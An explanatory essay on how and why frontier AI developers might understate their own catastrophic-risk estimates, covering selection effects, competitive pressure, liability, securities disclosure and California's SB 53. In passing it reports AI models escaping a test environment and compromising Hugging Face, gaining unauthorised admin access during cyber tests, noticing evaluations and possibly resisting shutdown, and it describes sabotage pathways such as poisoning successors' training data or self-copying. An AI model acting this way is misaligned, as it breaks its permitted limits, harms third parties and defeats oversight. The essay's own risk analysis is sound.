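# Why AI developers might understate their own estimates of catastrophic risk

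## What a self-reported risk estimate is and what it means to understate one

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some now publish judgements of how likely their own models are to cause or contribute to a catastrophe, such as an epidemic from an engineered pathogen or the loss of control over an AI system. Such a judgement is a *self-reported risk estimate*. It can be a number, but it is usually a *risk grade*, a verbal level such as "very low" or "low". Developers gain from selling the models they grade, so their grades may be too favourable. It is hard to establish whether they are, partly because it is often unclear exactly what the developer has estimated.

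### The parts of an estimate

The claim "the risk is very low" is too vague to check. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Abaluck (2026) lists what a forecast must specify to be as definite as a contract on a betting market: the situation it assumes, the harmful event and its minimum severity, the deadline, the people and places that count, and the causal role the model must play. His example assumes that OpenAI releases a future model, "GPT-7", before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The forecast is the chance that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people worldwide by June 1, 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause.

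Published estimates are looser than this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers four *threat models*, or types of catastrophe: sabotage by an AI model inside an organisation, runaway automation of research, and two kinds of chemical or biological weapons production. Within a threat model, the company examines *pathways*, the specific routes to harm. In the sabotage threat model, for instance, an AI model might poison the training data of its successors or copy itself to outside computers.

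The event being estimated varies from document to document. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. California law sets a far lower threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack carried out autonomously by an AI system that did $2 billion of damage would meet California's threshold but quite possibly not Anthropic's, so one company could honestly give two different estimates for the same model. In the sabotage threat model, the event is an act that makes a later catastrophe more likely, and Anthropic gives a proportional increase of 50% or more as its example. A 50% increase would raise a 2% chance of catastrophe to 3%.

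A risk estimate also depends on which models it covers. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, a report covers every model publicly available on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers models in internal use if the company judges that they pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models. A model still in training can fall outside the estimate.

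Risk estimates often omit the time span they cover. The February summary table, for example, gives no period for its grades. The period matters because a constant risk of 0.1% a year is about 1% over ten years. If one reader takes "very low" to cover the next few months and another takes it to cover the next decade, the figures they have in mind may differ by a factor of ten or more.

A last ambiguity is whether the estimate covers absolute or marginal risk. *Absolute risk* is the whole risk a model poses, while *marginal risk* is only what the model adds to the risk already posed by rivals' models or existing tools. Suppose five developers sell models that would each help a terrorist equally well. Each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change almost nothing, even if the total risk is large. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge significant absolute risk even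 where its marginal contribution is small. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in its decision to proceed, its chief executive, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must all approve the risk report.

### Three statements that sound alike

A developer's estimate of the risk from its current models differs from a finding about a *threshold*, though the two are easy to confuse. A threshold is a level of capability or risk that, once reached, obliges the developer to add safeguards, report or delay. For example, Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and AI is plausibly the cause. This threshold is defined by what models can do and how fast the field moves, and doesn't include a probability of harm.

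Whether a model reaches a capability threshold does not determine its risk grade. A model below the threshold can get the worse grade, and safeguards can keep the grade low for a model with worrying abilities. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not yet give well-resourced teams meaningful help with novel chemical or biological weapons. It still graded that risk "low", with substantial uncertainty, which was the least reassuring of its four grades. For more familiar chemical and biological weapons, it ran the same model under enhanced protections and graded the risk "very low but not negligible". A model below the threshold is therefore not necessarily safe, and a developer that reports only the threshold finding has not given a risk estimate.

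Estimates of catastrophic risk from AI as a whole have a broader scope. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. This need not contradict his company's estimate of "very low", because his figure covers every developer, models not yet built and an open-ended period. The two estimates are still loosely related, since a catastrophe would have to involve some developer's models. Anyone who accepts the higher figure should therefore expect some developer's honest report to eventually give an estimate above "very low".

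### Who asks for estimates, and what they get

Much of the reporting began with the companies' own policies. Twelve developers published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept. Many used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Anthropic's framework goes further than most on reporting. It requires a risk report every three to six months that assesses each threat model and the overall risk. The company's own experts draft the report, and the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether it is adequate.

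Governments have since built on these frameworks. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models are trained with more than a set amount of computation. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, normally every three months, which the office keeps confidential. The law doesn't require a numerical estimate, and it leaves the method largely to the company, because the assessments it covers are those the company makes under its own framework.

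The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its text, in *A. 9449*, has the same definition of catastrophic risk and nearly the same assessment duties. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closest to requiring a probability. Signatories model how each risk could unfold and test their AI models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says they then use the findings to assess the probability and severity of every identified risk. But AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that the assessment may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, so a developer can comply by grading a risk without giving a numerical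 probability.

The public mostly sees risk estimates as verbal grades, which leave out how much a risk has changed. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its grade for misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" to "low" (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*). A reader can tell from these grades that the risk rose, but not whether it doubled or rose a hundredfold.

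Some proposals would replace verbal descriptions of risk with numbers. Abaluck wants an outside body with access to developers' code and research notes to run AI forecasting systems, whose probability estimates would trigger regulation if they rose too high. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, argues that the US government should have severe AI risks priced the way insurers already price hypothetical terrorist attacks. Neither proposal would leave the estimate to the developer alone. Stelling and colleagues would have companies themselves state the risk they tolerate as a probability and a severity, arguing that outsiders could then see if a standard slipped.

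### What counts as understatement

A developer *understates* a risk when it reports a lower estimate than an assessor with no stake would reach from the evidence the developer holds, whether or not anyone intended it. This depends on the evidence, not on what later happens. A developer that reports a 0.1% risk when its own test results supported 5% has understated the risk, even if no catastrophe follows. If a catastrophe does follow a reported 0.1% risk, the developer may still have read its evidence correctly and been unlucky.

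It also matters that the evidence is the developer's own, because an outsider who reads only what the developer publishes may reach a higher estimate if the reassuring test results are confidential, or a lower one if the alarming results are.

An understatement can have any of three sources. In *deliberate misreporting*, people at the company believe one figure and publish a lower one. In *judgement bent by interest*, they believe the figure they publish, but it rests on many small choices that were made in the way that suited the company, such as which scenarios to leave out, when to stop testing, and how to read an ambiguous result. In *selection*, each estimate may be honest and unbiased, but the distortion comes from which developers end up reporting or deploying.

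Selection is the least intuitive, so an example with invented numbers may help. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models and identical evidence, from which a careful outsider would put the risk at 1%. Their honest estimates are 0.4%, 0.7%, 1.0%, 1.3% and 1.6%. Each will release its model only if its estimate is 1% or less, and only those that release publish anything. The public therefore sees the three lowest estimates, which average 0.7%. Two of the three are too low and none is too high, even though no developer lied or was biased toward a low figure. The developers that release their models are also disproportionately those that underestimated the risk.

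Selection can mislead in a different way when reporting is voluntary. If the more careful companies are the ones that volunteer, their low risk estimates may be accurate but still a poor guide to the risk at other companies.

The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one source of understatement can leave the others untouched. California and New York both forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and both exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. These laws target lying and would be much harder to use against a sincere estimate that leaned in the convenient direction, since a prosecutor would have to show that it was unreasonable in a field with few settled methods. Disinterested assessors could correct biased judgement, but they would not fix selection if they only saw the models that companies chose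 to release. Reporting on internal models helps with selection. California's summaries of risk from internal use can cover some of those models, and Anthropic's August report discussed a model the company had no plans to release.

### Why a low figure settles nothing

A biased developer with a dangerous model and an honest developer with a harmless one would both publish "very low". Readers can't distinguish the two by the grade alone, so a run of low grades is not evidence of bias. Current models may really be unlikely to cause a catastrophe, because they lack some necessary ability or because the safeguards work.

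Catastrophes are so rare that counting them, as one checks a weather forecaster by counting rainy days, is a nearly useless way to test a risk estimate. Suppose a developer reports a risk of 0.1% a year and a critic says 1%. A catastrophe, which everybody is trying to prevent, would favour the critic's estimate by ten to one. A year without one would favour the developer's estimate by less than 1.01 to one, and even a hundred such years (ten such developers for a decade, treated as independent) would favour it by only about 2.5 to one.

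A better comparison is between the developer's estimate and one from an assessor who has seen the same evidence and has no stake in the result. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, has done something like this. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on unredacted drafts, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents its own pilot assessment of misalignment risk inside four companies. A gap between two estimates may only reflect a difference in what was estimated, unless both cover the same event, models and period, and both are of absolute risk or both of marginal risk. Grades are harder to compare than numbers, because two assessors can both write "low" for risks that differ tenfold.

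A single gap between a developer's estimate and an outside one would not be enough to show bias. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that experts disagree on the probability of severe harms from AI, so disinterested assessors will differ among themselves too. If developers were biased, their figures would repeatedly fall below the outsiders' range, and by more when a higher figure would hurt the company more. If their figures fell above and below that range about equally often, that would look like ordinary uncertainty.

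Catastrophes are too rare to test a forecaster's accuracy, but more common events could provide enough cases. Abaluck suggests testing forecasters on questions such as how an unreleased model will score on a benchmark or whether a security incident short of disaster will occur. Developers could be tested the same way. If a developer repeatedly had more security incidents than it expected, outsiders would have a reason to doubt its estimates of catastrophic risk, though it might still judge the two kinds of event differently.

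Upward revisions are weaker evidence of understatement than they look. A developer that always started too low would have to keep raising its grades, and Anthropic's grade for misalignment has risen. But each report covers newer and more capable models than the last, so an unbiased assessor might have raised the grade too.

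## What a high estimate costs a developer

A developer that judges its own model dangerous may lose time to rivals, take on new regulatory duties, alarm its customers and staff, and create evidence for anyone who later sues. The delay and the duties mostly follow from a finding that the model has crossed a capability threshold, while legal exposure and reputational damage can follow from the risk grade itself. A company can therefore have a reason to understate one of these judgements but not the other.

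### Delay, and rivals who don't wait

The clearest recent case is OpenAI's unreleased model Astra. On August 7, 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had hacking abilities at the "Critical" level, the top threshold in its Preparedness Framework, which is its counterpart to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), that was enough for OpenAI to slow work on the model and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

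OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after that. New monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it watched. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused any development over safety.

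OpenAI did not conclude that Astra met the threshold until September 1, in *Path to Astra*. By then the company had already faced more than three weeks of delay, because its framework imposed delay even when the company was uncertain. If its staff had felt slightly surer that Astra fell short, they could have avoided some of that delay without lying.

It is unclear how much of the cost they could have avoided. OpenAI was tightening security partly because, in July, other OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI gave no figure for lost revenue. Developers also like to advertise their sacrifices, so their descriptions of the cost probably overstate it somewhat.

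A delay hurts the company that makes it and may help its rivals. Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its own safeguards made one unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that this could put the two companies on different release schedules just as both prepared to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a similar complaint in October, when he answered a critic with a list of safety measures, including strong filters on biological questions, that he called "very costly to us commercially". The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the costs were substantial, though he thinks other considerations forced the company's decision in several cases.

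### Clauses that let a developer match its competitors

Some developers' safety frameworks account for competitive pressure. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the thirteen frameworks that existed in October 2025 and found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

OpenAI's clause was the most detailed. If another developer built or released a system with "High" or "Critical" capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI could reduce its own safeguards. It first had to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would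 revise the framework. Google DeepMind allowed itself to adjust its security levels if a model's abilities did not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security.

Meta counted a model as critical only if a given catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Under a literal reading of that rule, two equally dangerous models from different companies could each keep the other below the critical threshold.

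Such clauses could make a developer's estimates of absolute risk more honest, since the developer can admit that a model is dangerous and still avoid the most expensive safeguards. But it would then be tempted to exaggerate how capable the rival's model is and how weak its protections are. It knows much less about the rival's model than about its own, because competitors may overstate what their models can do and keep some safeguards confidential. Williams and colleagues warn that a company may also overrate its own safeguards and underrate its competitors', and that competition could make this worse.

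The claim that a second dangerous model adds little is also doubtful for some risks. It is most plausible when the risk is a terrorist who needs only one model and can easily switch to another. But if two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause development and deployment, whatever its rivals did, if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

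The policy gives a reason that goes beyond commercial interest. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The company concedes that this situation had not yet arisen.

Version 3.0 requires Anthropic to delay in only two situations, both involving models that could double the pace of AI progress. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a similarly strong argument. It must then delay until it can too. Neither situation covers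 a close race in which one competitor with such a model cannot make that argument. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it may still pause voluntarily.

In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) says that the safeguards required at higher capability levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, and that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. It says it considered defining the higher safeguards so that compliance would be easy, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

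If a company's rules attach too heavy a consequence to an honest risk estimate, the company can understate the risk or change the rules. Anthropic publicly changed its rules. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers saw this as a broken promise. But the change probably helps keep the company's risk estimates honest, because a high estimate no longer commits it to stopping, so it has less to gain from a low one. The drawback for outsiders is that a candid warning now obliges the company to do less.

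### Duties and fines

Hardly any law yet penalizes a developer for a high estimate of catastrophic risk. The summaries that California and New York require are due whether or not the results are alarming. But California also creates indirect pressure by requiring large developers to follow their own published frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a threshold that a company wrote voluntarily can become enforceable.

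The fine is only 0.2% of the $500 million in annual revenue at which the main duties begin, and a few weeks' delay to a leading model would surely cost far more. Still, the rule gives companies a reason to promise little. Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was answering, complained that Anthropic was the first company to create a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", with no binding commitments on the internal use of models. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility.

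The EU's Code of Practice ties the decision to proceed more closely to risk, because signatories agree to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. Each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it can adjust the standard as well as the estimate. If developers, rather than an outside body, supplied the forecasts in Abaluck's scheme, they would have a much stronger motive to lower them, because a high forecast would itself trigger regulation.

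A high estimate could also prompt new laws. Anthropic says its uncertainty about whether models have crossed its thresholds has made the public case for industry-wide action weak. A clear finding of danger would presumably strengthen that case. Companies that oppose regulation would want to avoid such laws, while those that want binding rules for everybody might welcome them.

### Customers, investors and staff

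A high estimate can also damage a developer's reputation, although this is harder to document than delay. Suppose five companies sell equally dangerous models and only one of them reports a substantial risk. Customers and investors who compare the five reports will think that company's model is the worst, even though the company was only more candid. The company suffers most of the damage, but its rivals also have reason to resent the report, since their models resemble the one it describes.

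It is uncertain whether buyers behave this way. A business that uses an AI model to write software may care a lot about whether the model leaks data but very little about whether it could help someone make a pathogen. Williams and colleagues also suggest that a company known for safety may earn a "trust premium" with customers, partners and recruits.

The risk of losing staff may even give a developer a reason to publish a high estimate. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that OpenAI would have lost more researchers if it had not paused. Axios notes that OpenAI's head of ethics and head of safety systems had both recently left, though that alone doesn't show that they left over safety. If Freedman is right, researchers leave when management ignores a high estimate. Executives would then have a reason to publish a high estimate if they intend to slow down, but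 to keep the estimate low if they don't.

### A written estimate in court

If a model contributes to a disaster, a written risk estimate helps the victims' lawyers show that the developer saw it coming. Williams and colleagues point out that a company that has acknowledged a risk and later weakens its safeguards can hardly argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Proof that a company knew of a danger and went ahead can also support punitive damages, which courts add to compensation as punishment. The company and its insurers would pay only after a disaster, possibly years after the estimate.

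Corporate lawyers use the Ford Pinto memo as their standard warning. In 1973, Ford engineers compared the costs and benefits of a proposed rule on fuel leaks. They estimated that the rule would prevent 180 burn deaths, 180 serious burn injuries and 2,100 vehicle fires. At $200,000 per death, $67,000 per injury and $700 per vehicle, the benefit came to about $49.5 million. Fitting 12.5 million cars and light trucks with an $11 part would cost about $137 million, so the engineers concluded that the rule was not worthwhile. After a magazine published the memo in 1977, it became a well-known example of a company letting customers burn to save money.

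The legal scholar Gary Schwartz explained in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that Ford wrote the memo for the federal safety regulator and took the $200,000 figure from that regulator. Ford was analysing rollovers across all American vehicles, whereas the Pinto's notorious defect was a fuel tank that could rupture in a rear-end collision. The jury in the best-known Pinto trial did not have the memo in evidence, but it did hear about Ford's own crash tests and the low price of the available fixes. In 1978 it awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million. The case therefore still shows the danger to a company of documenting what it knows about a risk.

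The economist W. Kip Viscusi tested the effect of such an analysis in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000). He gave nearly 500 jury-eligible adults a short account of a carmaker whose faulty electrical design caused four burn deaths a year. A safer design would have cost $16 million a year. In some versions, the company had done no cost-benefit analysis. In others, it had done one and valued each life at either $800,000, the amount courts had awarded the victims' families, or $3 million, the figure federal regulators used. The benefit of the safer design was therefore $3.2 million or $12 million a year, and the company kept the old design in both cases.

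The mock jurors tended to set higher punitive damages against the company that had done the analysis. They also punished it more when it had used the $3 million figure, even though a company that values lives more highly will adopt more safety measures. Viscusi attributed this to anchoring, meaning that the larger number gave jurors a higher starting point for setting damages.

The participants each read a brief scenario, without hearing opposing lawyers or deliberating with other jurors, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real trials. They may also have been offended by the price put on human life, which a risk grade doesn't include. Anthropic's reports come closer than most to the kind of document that offended them, because the company's policy requires it to explain why a model's benefits justify its risks.

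Viscusi's results suggest that a cautious lawyer would prefer no written estimate. Frontier developers mostly have to write assessments, because their own policies and now the law require them, but they can still use vague words instead of numbers. Penalties for false statements limit how much they can understate the risk.

Careful records can also protect a company. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that thorough documentation reduces a responsible developer's liability, and they cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers said the same. This is compatible with Viscusi's finding, because records help a company that responded to the danger it found, whereas his carmaker had studied the danger and left the design alone.

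### Why the harm itself restrains the firm so little

A company that understates a risk may skip a safeguard and cause the disaster it played down. For ordinary accidents, the fear of this often discourages a company from understating risks, since a firm that injures its customers loses sales and pays damages. The incentive is weaker for a catastrophe, because most of the victims would be strangers to the company and it cannot pay out more than it owns.

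Lawyers call a firm *judgment-proof* when its assets fall short of the damages it might owe. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists this among the distortions that lead firms to take too little care. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has $200 billion in assets and runs a 0.1% annual risk of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $200 million. Halving the risk would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion a year but the developer's expected loss by at most $100 million, so a developer that considered only its own finances would not spend $1 billion a year on a safeguard that did this.

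Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the firm, any further harm makes no financial difference to it. The firm loses $200 billion whether the harm is $1 trillion or $10 trillion, and its shareholders lose no more than their shares. The prospect of a government rescue would weaken the financial restraint further. In nuclear power, the United States made such a limit explicit with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the industry's liability for an accident at the insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues observe that the cap does not limit the harm itself.

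An obvious reply is that executives would die too if their model caused human extinction, and no limit on corporate liability would help them. This is a real restraint, and one that a factory owner who lives upwind of his own smoke does not face.

An executive's interest in his own survival addresses only part of the problem. A cyberattack that cost $50 billion, or an epidemic that killed a million people, would count as a catastrophe under California law but would probably leave any given executive unharmed. Even where the danger is global, an executive who thinks only of himself ignores the other eight billion lives at risk. He might accept a 1% chance of dying in exchange for wealth, fame or a cure for his children's diseases, as some mountaineers accept worse odds for less, but he would also be exposing the rest of the world to that risk without its consent.

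Competition also weakens an executive's personal reason to hold back. If he expects a rival to build an equally dangerous model next month, holding back makes him little safer, and he may think himself safer if his own company stays ahead. Amodei leads a frontier developer and puts the chance of a civilisational catastrophe at 10% to 25%, so fear of that outcome evidently need not stop someone from building the technology.

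Fear also motivates only people who believe in the danger. Trout considers overconfidence common among the founders of young AI companies, and an executive who sincerely thinks the risk is negligible will not feel a personal threat that could make him reconsider. One who does feel threatened has a strong reason to commission an accurate estimate for his own use, but not necessarily to publish it.

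## What pushes a developer towards candour or overstatement

Hiding a danger can be risky for a developer, because investors may sue and employees may disclose it. Some critics argue that AI companies profit from frightening people, in which case the companies' public estimates might be too high rather than too low.

### Warnings to investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a prospectus describing the main risks of the investment. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the document misstates or leaves out an important fact, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A needless warning rarely does the company much harm, since investors expect a long list, so its lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of.

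Anthropic's prospectus is an extreme case. In the version that Reuters reviewed in September 2026, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might resist being shut down. Risk factors filled about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body and the description of the business filled 48, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, gave risk factors about 38 of 277 pages. Risk factors took up about 94 of roughly 300 pages in the version that Anthropic made public on October 26, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

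Both companies faced the same law, so the law alone can't explain why Anthropic wrote twice as much. Length is also a poor measure of danger. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives 69,800 words for Anthropic's risk factors and 15,600 for Meta's, but also 50,400 for those of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that isn't known as a threat to humanity.

The specific admissions are more revealing. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic also told investors that its models may notice when they are being evaluated, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Securities law gave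 Anthropic a reason to disclose the break-ins. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled, in a suit against Facebook, that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened.

However, the law rewards a company for mentioning a risk, which is much easier than estimating it. The statement that AI "could" pose existential risks is true whether the chance is one in a million or one in ten. A vague warning protects the company from investors who might claim it hid the danger, and gives a disaster victim's lawyer less evidence than a written estimate would. A company lawyer worried about both kinds of lawsuit would probably recommend a long list of warnings with no probabilities.

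Securities law is also about financial losses. Before the filing, the website The State of AI predicted that Anthropic would discuss catastrophe in terms of regulation, reputation and liability. This was partly right, as Anthropic treated catastrophe as a business problem and warned that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover one. But it also told investors that its own technology might be an existential danger, and acknowledged that people "within our organization" share the concern.

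Mills calls the filing unusually candid. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objects that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". They are probably judging it by different standards, since the filing is startling compared with other companies' prospectuses but milder than what some of Anthropic's own researchers say in public.

### California's ban on false statements

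California's SB 53 bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether or not any investor loses money. According to AGORA's online copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the ban applies to every frontier developer and also covers statements about how the developer manages the risk. The large developers that bear the law's main duties also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Only these large developers can be fined for false statements, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect the fines.

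Because the good-faith exemption covers only reasonable statements, an executive who stated an absurdly low figure could still break the law, even if they sincerely believed it. In principle the ban also covers exaggerated risks, though it's hard to imagine the state prosecuting a company for overstating them.

Legislators softened the bill before passing it. They added the good-faith exemption, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

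The whistleblower protections may deter lying more than the fine does. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee who reasonably believes the company has made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk can now report it to the authorities and is legally protected from retaliation. Employees responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents can also report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger even when the company has broken no law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and must normally share the reports with directors every quarter.

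Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 employees have seen test results that contradict a published claim, and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 64%. Real employees influence one another, so a loyal or frightened staff might all keep quiet. Even so, an executive who plans a lie that dozens of people would recognise takes a considerable risk of being exposed.

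The law's whistleblower protections don't cover the contractors whom developers often hire to attack their models in search of flaws. The state's penalty for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier developer, although the employee can also sue for damages. If the employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to their dismissal, the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

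Whistleblowers can only expose what they recognise as wrong. If the whole risk team shares an optimistic reading of the evidence, nobody has anything to report.

Banning false statements may also encourage companies to say less. Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, debated whether the penalty would have this effect. One thought the ban was good overall, as long as companies also had to disclose enough detail about catastrophic risk. SB 53 only partly meets that condition, because developers must summarise their risk assessments but largely choose what to assess.

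### Are the incentives to mislead weak?

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose a list of facts that developers should report about the models they use internally. They concede that a developer could understate the risk from such a model if no outsider can check. But they argue that developers face "only weak incentives to mislead", because SB 53 makes them publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce this risk. The resulting record would help regulators and others confront a developer whose safety claims later proved wrong.

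A written record can deter a developer from misleading people, but it doesn't remove the motive. The developer still gains if a low estimate spares it a delay or an expensive safeguard, and the record hurts the developer only if somebody finds out the estimate was wrong.

A developer that makes a false factual claim might be caught. If it says that a human expert reviews every change to its training code, an employee or a leaked log could prove otherwise. Calling a risk "low" is much safer, because catastrophes are too rare to test the claim.

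The public also can't see much of the record. Developers send California their summaries of internal risk in confidence, and they may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator could still examine it.

In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the law has no mechanism to verify that companies keep their commitments and does not require them to reduce a catastrophic risk once they have identified it. Without verification, a developer is less likely to be caught understating a risk, but if it has no duty to reduce the risk, it also has less reason to understate it.

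A developer can also avoid both lying and embarrassment by not looking for problems, and a ban on false statements does little to prevent this. Charnock and colleagues themselves warn that pressure to publish information about internal governance could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely.

So the argument seems right about outright lies about facts, especially in companies where many people know the truth. It is much weaker for the overall risk grade, which depends on judgement and on what the company chose to investigate. SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how much it deters developers.

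### The charge of exaggeration

A developer *overstates* a risk if it reports a higher estimate than an assessor with no stake would reach from the same evidence. Critics suggest two possible motives. One is advertising, since a model that could endanger the world must be impressively powerful. The other is *regulatory capture*, in which a company shapes rules to suit itself, for instance by promoting requirements that its rivals would find harder to meet.

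Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, argued in 2023 that some large technology companies were stoking fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture regulators. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks AI is so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called the idea that he wants to control the industry an "outrageous lie" (Lichtenberg 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). Huang has a commercial interest in the dispute, since Amodei supports limits on chip exports to China that would cost Nvidia sales, though his criticism could still be correct.

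The advertising theory is plausible for claims about what a model can do. Before releasing its Mythos model, Anthropic published detailed benchmark results and announced a significant leap in the model's hacking abilities. A bank could read such an announcement as a warning, or as a reason to buy the model to test its own defences. But customers also want a product that won't act against them, so a company would ideally advertise its model as both extraordinarily powerful and safely under control. A company that wrote its risk reports to attract customers would therefore exaggerate the model's abilities and understate the danger that remains after safeguards. So the published risk grades could be too low even if the advertising theory is true.

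The theory fits less well with the best-known recent warning. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), publicly backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. The warning came a few weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that people widely took it for either a communications blunder or "fear marketing".

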